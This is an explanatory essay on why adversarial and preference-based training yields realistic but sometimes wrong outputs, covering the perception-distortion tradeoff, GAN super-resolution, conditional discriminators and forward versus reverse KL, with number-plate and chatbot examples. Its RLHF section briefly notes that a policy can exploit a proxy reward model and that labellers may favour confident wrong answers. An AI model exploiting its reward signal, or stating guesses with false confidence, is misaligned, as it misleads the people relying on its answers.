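# Mode-seeking and mode-covering behaviour in adversarial and preference-based training

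## Realistic outputs, correct outputs and the training losses that reward each

A generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce images or text, can fail to match its examples in two ways. A mode-covering model produces all the kinds of output found in the examples, but also produces outputs that fall between those kinds. A mode-seeking model reproduces some kinds well and leaves out the rest. The distinction matters most when an output can look right but be wrong, as with restored photographs and chatbot answers.

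In a blurred photograph of a car's number plate, one character could be a 3 or an 8 because the curves on the right are visible but the blur has erased whatever was on the left. A network trained to restore such plates with a small average error returns a smear, a 3 with a pale grey left side. If the restoration network is instead trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish restored plates from real photographs, until its plates pass for real ones, it returns a crisp digit. That digit may be wrong, and a viewer cannot tell from the restored image.

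The example is invented but ordinary. *Practical License Plate Recognition in Unconstrained Surveillance Systems with Adversarial Super-Resolution* (2019) describes a plate restorer of the second kind, and in *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution* (2024) a spot of light led two restoration networks to draw a "J" where a third drew a "3". A wrong character can also cost somebody something. Software in Roseville, California, took a 9 on one man's plate for an 8 at least six times and flagged his car as stolen or linked to a felony, as Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) recounts. (That software reads plates and does not redraw them.)

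Like the plate restorer, a language model can produce a realistic output that is wrong. Suppose someone asks it when a small town's bridge opened, and it answers "1908" in a fluent sentence with no sign of doubt. The bridge may have opened in 1903. A probable answer is not necessarily a verified one. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (Lungu and Johnson, 2026) illustrates this with the light bulb. Asked who invented it, a chatbot gives the statistically likely answer, Thomas Edison, and may leave out Joseph Swan, who was working on the same invention at the same time.

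### Distributions, modes and divergences

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The plate reader in *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates* (Lorch, Agarwal and Farid, 2019) outputs one distribution for each character position, with 37 probabilities for the 26 letters, the ten digits and an empty slot. Before anyone looks at the photograph, the probability is spread over many characters. The photograph rules out most of them. The posterior is the distribution over the true answers that are still possible once the input is known.

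Suppose the posterior for the blurred plate puts 60% on the 3 and 40% on the 8. A mode is a region where a distribution puts much of its probability, so this posterior has two modes. A network never has the posterior itself, only an estimate learned from examples. Sometimes that estimate is the most useful output. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Blur*, warns forensic examiners that some footage supports only a list of candidate characters, and that forcing a complete reading may go beyond the evidence.

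Whole images also have a probability distribution, although there are too many possible images to list. It assigns nearly all the probability to photographs of plates and almost none to plates with half-grey digits.

A divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are equal. Total variation distance, the easiest to compute, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose 60% of a large pile of plates like the blurred one are really 3s, the rest are 8s, and a network restores every one as a 3. The two distributions differ by 40 percentage points on each digit, so the distance is 0.4. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, relate this distance to how well an observer can tell real images from restored ones. If an observer is shown one image that is equally likely to be real or restored, the best possible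 observer guesses its origin correctly with a probability of one half plus half the distance, here 70%. If the network always returned the smear, the distance would be 1 and that observer would always be right.

Other divergences weight the same differences in other ways. The value of the Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on whether one averages over the target's samples (forward KL) or the model's (reverse KL), and much of the argument about mode covering and mode seeking starts from that asymmetry.

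### What a regression loss rewards

A loss is the number that training reduces. A regression loss measures the distance between each output and its known target. Targets are easy to get in image restoration, because engineers can degrade sharp photographs and use the originals as targets. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) shrank sharp images to a quarter of their width and height and trained a network to reconstruct the originals.

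The usual regression loss for images is squared error, which is the squared difference in brightness at each pixel, averaged over the image. Consider one pixel on the left of the doubtful digit, where an 8 has ink and a 3 has none, and call ink 1 and bare plate 0. An output of 0, as in a crisp 3, is off by 1 in 40% of cases, so its average squared error is 0.4. An output of 1, as in a crisp 8, is off by 1 in the other 60%, so its average is 0.6. An output of 0.4, a pale grey, averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is lower than either crisp digit. Squared error therefore rewards a blurred output when the input leaves two answers open, and the blur doesn't mean that training has failed. Ledig and colleagues describe such outputs as "pixel-wise averages of plausible solutions".

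The best output depends on how answers are scored. If the score counts correct digits, the best answer is a 3, which is right six times in ten. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) reports that a 2026 contest in restoring and reading plates gave +2 for a right character, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns 3*p* − 1 on average, so guessing beats leaving a blank only when *p* exceeds one third. The paper's contest entry abstains on uncertain positions, with a threshold of 0.33. The 3 is still worth guessing under this rule, but a blank would be better if the blur had left four equally likely characters.

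### Generator against discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the training method that produces the crisp digit. It uses two networks. The generator produces images. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. Training alternates between them:

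1. With the generator fixed, an update to the discriminator raises its output on a batch of real images and lowers it on a batch of generated ones.
2. With the discriminator fixed, an update to the generator changes its images in whatever direction raises the discriminator's output. The discriminator is a differentiable function, so calculus supplies that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In theory, if both networks have unlimited capacity, training ends when the generator's distribution equals that of the data and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

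Their generator starts from random noise and has no particular image to reproduce. A restoration network starts from the degraded photograph, and engineers usually keep a second loss that penalises differences between its output and the true image. Ledig and colleagues add a content loss to one thousandth of a loss based on the discriminator's output. The content loss measures the distance to the true image, either in pixels or in features that another network extracts.

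The discriminator soon gives a smeared restoration of the blurred plate a low score, because no real plate has half-grey strokes. A crisp 3 and a crisp 8 both score well. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the ideal discriminator's output for an image is the image's probability in the real data, divided by the sum of that probability and the image's probability under the generator. If the network restores every doubtful plate as a 3, the output for a 3 falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or 0.375, and an occasional 8 would score much better. So the discriminator rewards the right share of 8s, but if it sees only the finished image, it has no information about whether the 8s are on the plates that really had them. The discriminator in *Practical License Plate Recognition* has an extra branch for counting characters, but a count doesn't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Ledig and colleagues note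 that methods which invent finer detail may be less suited to medicine or surveillance.

### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict text. It can then be trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in three steps. Developers first teach the model to respond to questions with answers. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one score. Its training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. In the last step, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A variant, direct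 preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and updates the language model directly on the compared pairs. Both methods count as preference training.

Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective, and an unrestrained policy can exploit the difference. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a copy of the language model from before preference training. The regularisation strength, β, sets the weight of this penalty.

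This procedure doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Some prompts don't have one, as in Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Even when there is a right answer, the comparison records only which answer somebody liked better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. A labeller who can't check the date could easily prefer "The bridge opened in 1908" to "I think 1903, though I'm not certain" because it sounds more confident. When a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code, developers can use a verifiable reward instead of human preferences.

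### Faithfulness, realism and plausibility

Discriminators, reward models and human evaluators all evaluate outputs, so each is called a *judge* here. A judge's verdict is distinct from two other things people mean when they call an output good.

Faithfulness is how close an output is to the true answer for its input. Its opposite, measured as average error, is distortion. Realism is how hard it is to tell a model's outputs, taken together, from real examples. Image researchers call it perceptual quality, and Blau and Michaeli define it by the divergence between the distributions of restored and natural images. An output is plausible if the person or model judging it is likely to accept it as right, whether or not it is.

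A reconstruction of the number plate can be faithful, realistic or plausible without being the other two. The smear is the most faithful output by average squared error, but nobody would mistake it for a photograph or accept it as a reading. To achieve realism alone, Blau and Michaeli suggest ignoring the input and returning real images at random. A set of such plates would be indistinguishable from genuine ones because they are genuine, but an investigator who compared one with the blurred original would see at once that it was a different plate. A program that prints a 3 in plain type on a white card could achieve plausibility alone. The investigator accepts the 3 because its curves fit the blur, although the card looks nothing like a photograph and the digit was actually an 8.

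A crisp, photographic 3 on a plate that had an 8 causes trouble because it is realistic and plausible but wrong. *HalluGen* (2025) calls such outputs hallucinations, "plausible but incorrect structures", and connects them with the emphasis on realism in image restoration. Plausibility also depends on who is judging. A clerk who looks up the plate and finds that it belongs to a motorcycle will reject a reading that the investigator accepted.

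### Where a wrong digit can come from

Errors in realistic outputs can come from committing to one answer, from favouring common answers, or from a judge that misses mistakes. Each source has a different remedy, and how much each one contributes is an open question for both the plate restorer and the language model.

Even a perfect network will make some errors if it commits to one answer. If 40% of plates like this one are 8s, a network that returns a single crisp digit will be wrong on some of them, however well it has learned the posterior and however good its judge is. A network trained with squared error avoids committing by returning a blurred average of the possible digits. There is no useful average of 1903 and 1908 in text, but a model can write "either 1903 or 1908", and developers could reward it for doing so.

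Mode-seeking favours common answers, which can reduce the overall error rate. A network that draws 3s and 8s at random in their true proportions, 60 to 40, gets 48% of these plates wrong, while one that always draws a 3 gets only 40% wrong. But the second network gets every plate with an 8 wrong, because it never draws an 8. When a model narrows this way until it produces only a few of the outputs it should be able to produce, researchers call it mode collapse.

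To isolate the judge's effect, we can use a slightly sharper photograph, in which the left side of the digit is just visible and the posterior leaves hardly any doubt that it is an 8. There is no significant second mode, so committing to the most likely digit carries almost no risk of error. If the network still draws a 3, the cause may be poor training or a judge that scores a wrong digit at least as highly as a right one. A language model can be in the same position when the town's records clearly give 1903 but the people comparing its answers have not checked the records.

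## Why a discriminator makes regression outputs sharper and less accurate

On the doubtful number plate, a pale grey pixel had a lower average squared error than either ink or bare plate. The same thing happens whenever an input leaves several answers possible. Take one input, and let *m* be the mean of its posterior and *V* the posterior's variance, which is the average squared distance between the true answer and *m*. An output *a* then has an average squared error of

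*V* + (*a* − *m*)²

The choice of *a* doesn't affect *V*, and the other term is zero when *a* equals *m*, so the posterior mean minimises squared error. In an image, the argument applies to each pixel separately. The mean doesn't have to be a possible answer, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5, which isn't on any face.

A network trained on squared error approximates this mean. A discriminator pushes the output away from the mean and towards answers that could be real, which increases the expected squared error by (*a* − *m*)².

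### The cost of committing, in a two-valued example

Suppose the truth is either +1 or −1, each half of the time, and the input is a hint that matches the true sign in 80% of cases. When the hint is "+", the posterior puts 80% on +1 and 20% on −1, so its mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the hint is "−", the mean is −0.6. The average squared errors of the obvious ways to answer are easy to work out:

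- The posterior mean is off by 0.4 in 80% of cases and by 1.6 in the other 20%, which gives 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64.
- The likelier value, +1 for a "+" hint, is exactly right in 80% of cases and off by 2 in 20%. Its error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.80.
- Posterior sampling draws the output at random from the posterior, so a "+" hint gives +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The draw and the truth have different signs in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, and the error is 0.32 × 4 = 1.28.

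| Output | Average squared error | Wrong sign | Total variation distance from the truth's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (±0.6) | 0.64 | 20% | 1 |
| Likelier value (±1) | 0.80 | 20% | 0 |
| Posterior sample (±1) | 1.28 | 32% | 0 |
| Random sign, ignoring the hint (±1) | 2.00 | 50% | 0 |

An observer could tell that every 0.6 is fake, because the truth is never 0.6. Predicting the likelier value instead gives realistic outputs, half +1 and half −1, but its squared error is 0.16 higher than the mean's. This extra error comes entirely from committing to one answer, since no mode is missing, the posterior is exactly right, and no judge has overlooked anything.

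Committing to +1 doesn't produce more wrong signs, though. Anyone who reads 0.6 as "probably +1" will also be wrong in 20% of cases. The mean has a lower error because it is off by less when the sign is wrong. Its distance from 1 also indicates how much doubt remains. Changing the output from 0.6 to 1 removes that information, which matters unless the reader only needs the sign.

Sampling a value instead of picking the likelier one raises the share of wrong signs from 20% to 32%, and in this example it does not make the outputs more realistic.

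But picking the likeliest value doesn't always produce realistic outputs. Blau and Michaeli add a third possible truth, 0, and let the input be the truth plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. If +1 and −1 each have a probability of 0.4 and 0 has a probability of 0.2, the likeliest value is never 0, whatever the input, so a fifth of the truths are missing from the outputs. The likeliest values were also unrealistic when they denoised pictures made of 100 small tiles, each a handwritten digit or a blank. One tile in eleven was blank, but each particular digit image had a probability of only 1 in 59,400. As they added more noise, the posterior means turned blurry, while the likeliest-value estimates filled up with blanks because a blank was the most common single tile.

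### The perception-distortion function

An estimator is any rule, random or not, that produces an output from an input. Blau and Michaeli define the perception-distortion function *P*(*D*) as the smallest divergence between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real images that any estimator can achieve with an average distortion of at most *D*:

*P*(*D*) = min *d*(*p*_real, *p*_output), subject to average distortion ≤ *D*

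A low value of *P* means high realism. They prove that this function never increases as *D* increases, because a looser limit on distortion admits more estimators and excludes none. They also prove that it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

The proof of convexity uses a fair coin toss for each input to choose between the most realistic estimator with distortion *D*₁ and the most realistic one with distortion *D*₂. The average distortion of this mixture is halfway between *D*₁ and *D*₂, and its output distribution is an equal mixture of the two estimators' output distributions. For total variation, Kullback-Leibler and most other common divergences, the mixture's divergence from the real distribution is at most the average of the two estimators' divergences. The most realistic estimator at the halfway distortion therefore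 has a divergence no greater than that average. A biased coin gives the same bound, with a weighted average, for every other distortion between *D*₁ and *D*₂.

In the two-valued example, tossing a fair coin between the mean and the likelier value gives an error of 0.72 and a total variation distance of 0.5. No estimator with that error has a smaller distance, because every output at +1 or −1 adds at least 0.16 to the squared error, so the graph is a straight line from the mean to the likelier value. Blau and Michaeli point out that when the graph is curved instead, a small further gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism if distortion is already very low, and a small further gain in realism requires a large loss of accuracy if realism is already very high.

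The proof only requires the distortion measure to average over the components of a mixture. It therefore covers squared error, measures designed to match human vision, and distances between another network's features. Before this result, researchers commonly blamed the conflict between accuracy and appearance on squared error and looked for a better measure.

A function that never increases can still be flat, though, in which case there is no trade-off. Suppose distortion in the two-valued example is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. The more likely value then has the lowest possible distortion and is also perfectly realistic. Blau and Michaeli accept that such cases exist, but prove that if the input leaves real doubt about the answer and a single estimator minimises the distortion, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make that estimator unrealistic. If several estimators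 tie for the minimum, at least one of them is unrealistic.

The match breaks if +1 is the truth 60% of the time instead of half and the hint is still right 80% of the time. The likelier value still follows the hint, so it is +1 in only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases, not 60%. If +1 is the truth 90% of the time, it is the likelier value after either hint, and −1 disappears from the outputs.

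### Perfect realism costs at most twice the minimum squared error

Posterior sampling gives an upper limit on how much realism has to increase squared error. For a given input, the true answer and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior, which has variance *V*. Their difference therefore has mean zero and variance 2*V*, so the average squared error of sampling is 2*V*, double that of the posterior mean. In the two-valued example, the error is 1.28 for sampling and 0.64 for the posterior mean.

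Samples from the posteriors are also perfectly realistic. Each real answer is itself a draw from its input's posterior, so over many inputs the samples have the same distribution as the real answers. Blau and Michaeli conclude that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Image researchers usually report squared error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score on which higher is better. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels (dB), so perfect realism never requires a larger drop than that.

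Perfect realism often increases the error by less than that. In the two-valued example, choosing the likelier value gives an error of 0.80, which is 25% above the minimum. Blau and Michaeli also work through an example where the true value has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1, and the estimator receives that value with Gaussian noise added. If the noise also has variance 1, the posterior mean is half the input, with an error of 0.5. These means are too close to zero to match the distribution of real values. Multiplying the input by 0.71 instead of 0.5 restores the right spread without any random draw and raises the error only to 0.59.

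The factor of two applies only to squared error and to an ideal estimator. A badly trained network can have an error far above the limit and still produce unrealistic outputs.

### The combined loss

Restoration networks usually train on a weighted sum of a regression loss and an adversarial loss, the one based on the discriminator's output:

loss = distortion + λ × adversarial loss

If the discriminator is close to ideal for the current generator, the adversarial loss approximates a divergence between the output distribution and the real one. Blau and Michaeli identify λ as a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a fixed limit with a weighted term in the loss. The sum adds λ times the divergence to the distortion, instead of forbidding distortion above *D*. An estimator that minimises this sum must lie on the perception-distortion curve, because any estimator with the same distortion and a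 lower divergence would have a lower sum. Raising λ moves the minimum along the curve towards realism.

How the outputs change as λ rises depends on the divergence. With total variation in the two-valued example, changing every output from ±0.6 to ±1 adds 0.16 to the error and reduces the distance by 1, so the best outputs jump from ±0.6 to ±1 when λ passes 0.16. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, outputs of ±0.8 are half as far from the real distribution as outputs of ±0.6, and the best outputs move gradually from ±0.6 to ±1 as λ rises from 0 to 0.8.

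Blau and Michaeli trained networks to denoise the noisy digits using squared error plus a Wasserstein adversarial loss, with several values of λ between 0 and 0.3. As λ increased, the restored digits changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate, and the measured divergence fell steadily. One denoiser had the same squared error as the estimate that picks the most likely value, but its digits were far more realistic. They were also nearly as realistic as digits drawn at random without regard to the input, and had a much lower error. The measured curve appears to run close to the theoretical one, but the evidence is limited because Blau and Michaeli could compare the two precisely only at the low-distortion end, and they measured each denoiser's realism with the discriminator from its own training.

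λ has no universal scale, since its effect depends on the units of both losses. Veerabadran, Pourreza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distortion for Learned Video Compression*, gave weights of 0.005 to a pixel loss, 0.1 to a feature loss and 0.0001 to the adversarial loss. Those numbers don't mean that the discriminator had little influence.

### What the discriminator cost on photographs

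Ledig and colleagues used the combined loss in 2016, before the theory was developed, to train SRGAN, a super-resolution network that enlarges photographs. They first trained a network on squared error alone and then continued training it with a discriminator. On 100 test photographs, PSNR fell from 27.58 to 25.16 dB, while the average quality rating from 26 people rose from 2.29 to 3.56 on a scale of 1 to 5. The original photographs scored 4.46.

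That comparison changes two things at once, because SRGAN also replaced squared error with a distance between features from a separate image-recognition network. Results on a smaller set of 14 images make it possible to look at the changes separately:

| Training loss | PSNR (dB) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Feature distance, early layer | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Squared error + adversarial | 26.92 | 3.43 |
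| Feature distance, early layer + adversarial | 26.44 | 3.57 |
| Feature distance, deep layer + adversarial | 26.02 | 3.72 |

Adding a discriminator to squared error lowered PSNR by 1.57 dB, an increase of a little over 40% in squared error, and raised the rating by 0.45. But changing the regression loss lowered PSNR by 1.30 dB without a discriminator, so adversarial training can't account for the whole drop in SRGAN's accuracy. Ledig and colleagues also found small artefacts in some images from the network trained on squared error and the adversarial loss, and attributed them to competition between the two losses.

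If the squared-error network is close to the best possible, SRGAN's total loss of 2.47 dB is most of the 3 dB that perfect realism could require. Its outputs still fell short of perfect realism, since people rated the original images higher, at 4.32.

Blau and Michaeli looked for the same pattern in 16 super-resolution algorithms that enlarge images fourfold. They plotted each algorithm's distortion, measured in six ways, against its score on NIQE, an automatic measure of how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs. No algorithm had both very low distortion and very high realism on any of the six plots. Among the algorithms that came closest to combining the two, those with better realism had worse distortion. The most realistic algorithms had a root-mean-square error almost √2 times that of the most accurate ones, or about twice the squared error, in line with the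 3 dB limit. The tradeoff was weaker for distortion measures that capture semantic similarity.

The empty corner might only reflect what researchers had built by then, so the case for an unreachable region rests on the theorem. NIQE is also an imperfect substitute for a divergence because it scores images one at a time, and the automatic measures disagreed about two algorithms whose outputs had a cross-hatch pattern. But the corner stayed empty when the authors replaced NIQE with three other measures. Away from the corner, accuracy and realism can improve together, so a worse-looking image isn't necessarily more accurate.

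### Discriminators with and without the input

SRGAN's discriminator receives only a finished image. In the two-valued example, such a discriminator would accept an estimator that outputs the likelier value, but it would also accept one that reverses every hint and outputs −1 for "+" and +1 for "−". The reversing estimator is perfectly realistic but has an average squared error of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the regression loss is needed to rule it out. Together, the two losses favour the likelier value, because it has the smallest squared error of all the perfectly realistic estimators.

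A conditional discriminator receives both the input and the output and estimates the probability that the pair is real. In real pairs with a "+" hint, the answer is +1 in 80% of cases. If the generator always answers +1, the ideal discriminator's output for a "+" hint with +1 is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 0.44. Its output for a "+" hint with −1 is 1, because only real pairs contain that combination. The generator could therefore improve its adversarial score by sometimes answering −1. Generated pairs become indistinguishable from real ones only when the generator samples from the posterior.

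Giving the discriminator the input as well as the output can thus make the generator's outputs less accurate. In this example, the squared error rises from 0.80 to 1.28. But a conditional discriminator trains the generator to use the input even without a regression loss, and the outputs cover the full range of possible answers.

Isola, Zhu and colleagues compared both kinds of discriminator in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016). Their system, pix2pix, learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph. Its training loss combines a conditional adversarial loss with L1, the average absolute difference between output and target. They weighted L1 at 100 and the adversarial loss at 1, so λ in the notation above is 0.01.

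The posterior median minimises absolute error, so L1 doesn't always produce an average. In the two-valued example, the median is the more likely value. But for a pixel that could have any of several colours, the median is often a dull colour in between. The network painted a bus grey when trained on L1 alone, and red when trained with an added discriminator that judged single pixels. The input was a map of labelled regions, such as "road" and "car", which doesn't record colour, so the red was realistic but not based on the input.

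To measure the effect of each loss, Isola and colleagues trained networks to turn these label maps into street photographs. They then ran a recognition network on the results and counted the share of pixels that it assigned to the correct label:

- L1 alone scored 0.42.
- A discriminator without the input, used alone, scored 0.22. The generator collapsed to almost the same picture for every label map.
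- A conditional discriminator alone scored 0.57.
- L1 with a discriminator that didn't receive the input scored 0.64, and L1 with a conditional one scored 0.66.
- Real photographs scored 0.80.

These results fit the two-valued example well. Either a regression loss or a discriminator that receives the input can tie the output to the input. However, the score doesn't measure distance from the true photograph. A car of the wrong colour in the right place counts as fully correct, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.66 is not evidence that the discriminator made the images more faithful.

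It is also doubtful whether a conditional discriminator produces posterior sampling in practice. A network can sample only if something random affects its output. When Isola and colleagues added random noise as an input, the generator learned to ignore it. They switched to dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, but the outputs still varied only slightly. So a generator may produce one output for each input even though the ideal conditional discriminator would penalise this.

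In the reverse task, from photograph to label map, the input leaves much less doubt about the correct output. L1 alone labelled 86% of pixels correctly, L1 with the conditional discriminator 83%, and the conditional discriminator alone 74%. The adversarial outputs looked right at a glance but contained many small objects that weren't in the photograph. If the input completely determined the output, realism and accuracy wouldn't conflict, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, and imperfect training is a likelier cause of some of it. Isola and colleagues conclude that a regression loss is mostly sufficient for tasks of this kind.

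### Refinements of the theory

Blau and Michaeli proved that a trade-off exists but did not find a general formula for it. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found one for squared error combined with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages the squared distance that probability has to move and then takes the square root. They turn the question around and ask for the lowest distortion *D* at a given divergence *P*:

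*D*(*P*) = *D** + (*P** − *P*)², for *P* up to *P**

Here *D** is the error of the posterior mean, and *P** is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of posterior means and the real distribution. The formula follows from the split at the start of this section, in which any estimator's squared error is *D** plus its average squared distance from the posterior mean. An estimator with perfect realism therefore has the least error when it moves the distribution of posterior means onto the real distribution with the smallest average squared movement, which is *P** squared.

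In the two-valued example, the means at ±0.6 have to move 0.4 to reach ±1. Perfect realism therefore raises the error from 0.64 to 0.64 + 0.4² = 0.80, the same error as predicting the likelier value gives. The first steps away from the mean add little error. Reducing *P* from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 0.01, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.07.

The formula also shows when posterior sampling is the most accurate way to produce perfectly realistic images. Under an assumption that Freirich and colleagues consider reasonable for natural images, this is the case if the input determines part of the image exactly and contains no information about the rest. They expect this to be rare in practice, so other estimators can usually match the realism of posterior sampling with a lower squared error. Such an estimator can be deterministic if the posterior means are spread smoothly over the possible images.

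They also prove that weighted averages of the outputs of the posterior mean and the best perfectly realistic estimator give every optimal estimator between them. One can therefore choose a balance after training, without training a new network for each λ. To test this, they averaged the outputs of EDSR, an accurate super-resolution network, and ESRGAN, an adversarially trained one, and compared the results with 12 existing algorithms. One average had a root-mean-square error of 18.15, close to the 18.09 of a version of SRGAN, and better measured realism.

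The optimum here depends on the Wasserstein distance. Averaging ±0.6 and ±1 gives ±0.8, with an error of 0.68, which is an optimal compromise under the theory. But an observer who knows that real values are always ±1 would still recognise every 0.8 as a fake. The experiment has a similar weakness, because its measure of realism compared only the averages and covariances of small image patches, and these can match even when two sets of patches look different.

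*Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (2024) extends the theory to problems with a finite number of possible values, like the two-valued example. Most recent work moves along the tradeoff curve using diffusion models and related models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) starts from a decoded image that approximates the posterior mean, adds noise and removes it again. Adding more noise makes the result more realistic, and at the method's most realistic setting PSNR has dropped by 3 dB. By Freirich and colleagues' result, posterior sampling causes a drop of this size, and perfect realism is often possible with a smaller one.

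*Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) both build on the Wasserstein-2 formula. Neither the formula nor Blau and Michaeli's theorem depends on how an estimator was trained, so replacing the discriminator with a diffusion model doesn't remove the trade-off. But the formula has limits outside restoration. In compression, the number of bits is a third quantity to balance, and *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) notes that some optimality results, including closed-form expressions for Gaussian sources, don't carry over directly.

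*Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) still attributes the trade-off to the ambiguity of the input. Its method, PCFlow, avoids random posterior sampling and can restore an image in as few as three steps. The paper claims a better trade-off between distortion and realism than earlier methods achieved, but the theoretical limit is unchanged because it depends on how much information the degraded image has lost.

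## Which divergences cover modes and which seek them

Blau and Michaeli's theorem holds for almost any common divergence. But if a network can't match its target exactly, the choice of divergence affects what it learns. Some divergences heavily penalize the network for leaving out what the target contains, and others for producing things the target doesn't contain.

### Forward and reverse KL, term by term

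Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the target gives to an output *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the model gives to it. The two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence are:

forward KL: KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

reverse KL: KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

Forward and reverse KL are both sums over all possible outputs, or integrals for continuous quantities. Each averages the log of a probability ratio, weighted by the target's probabilities in forward KL and by the model's in reverse KL. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

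For the doubtful number plate, the target is 60% 3s, 40% 8s and no grey smears. If a model always draws a 3, forward KL is infinite because its term for the 8 is 0.4 × log(0.4/0). Reverse KL gives that term a weight of zero, so the total is just the term for the 3, which is 1 × log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats.

A second model might draw 3s and 8s in the right proportions but make one plate in ten a smear. Its forward KL is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, because the target gives smears zero probability and their term vanishes. Its reverse KL is infinite, because the smears contribute 0.1 × log(0.1/0). So forward KL is very sensitive to outputs the model misses, and reverse KL to outputs the target never produces.

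*TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models with rewards, draws the same contrast but overstates it by claiming that under reverse KL a model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". A model that reproduces only a share *w* of the target, in the right proportions, has a reverse KL of log(1/*w*), because the probability it takes from the missing part moves to the part it reproduces. The penalty is 0.51 when the missing digit makes up 40% of the target but only 0.01 when it makes up 1%, so reverse KL does little to make a model learn rare outputs.

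### Maximum likelihood is forward KL

Splitting the logarithm in forward KL gives

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

The first sum doesn't depend on the model. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *q*(*x*) over samples from the target. Training examples are such samples, so averaging −log *q*(*x*) over them estimates the cross-entropy. Minimising that average maximises the probability that the model assigns to the whole training set, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Language models learn to predict text this way.

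Forward KL is convenient because it needs only examples from the target. Reverse KL needs the target's probability, *p*, for each output the model produces, and this is unknown for data such as photographs. A discriminator avoids this problem. Its ideal output is *D* = *p* / (*p* + *q*), where *q* is the model's probability, so *D* / (1 − *D*) equals *p* / *q*, the ratio that reverse KL and many other divergences require.

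Minimising squared error is also a form of maximum likelihood. If the model is a Gaussian with centre *a* and a fixed variance σ², then −log *q*(*x*) is (*x* − *a*)² / 2σ² plus a constant, so the best *a* is the posterior mean. Forward KL produces the blurred plate when the model can represent only one peak of fixed width. A plate reader that gives each character its own probability can minimise the same divergence without blur by reporting 60% for the 3 and 40% for the 8.

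### One Gaussian fitted to two

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3, and the model is a single Gaussian. The model could span both peaks, with mean 0 and variance 10, or match the right-hand peak, with mean 3 and variance 1.

| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

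The forward values are easy to check. For a Gaussian model with mean *m* and variance *v*, the cross-entropy is

½ log(2π*v*) + (average of (*x* − *m*)² over the target) / 2*v*

The target's average squared distance from 0 is 1 + 9 = 10, so the broad model's cross-entropy is 2.07 + 0.50 = 2.57. For the narrow model, half of the target's samples have an average squared distance of 1 from the model's centre, and the other half have 1 + 36 = 37. The overall average is 19, so the cross-entropy is 0.92 + 9.50 = 10.42. Subtracting the target's entropy, 2.11, gives a forward KL divergence of 0.46 for the broad model and 8.31 for the narrow one.

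The narrow model's reverse KL is close to log 2, or 0.69, because nearly all of its samples fall under the right-hand peak, where the target's density is half the model's. The broad model's reverse KL, computed by numerical integration, is 0.94. It is this high because a quarter of the model's samples fall between −1 and +1, where the target has only 2% of its probability.

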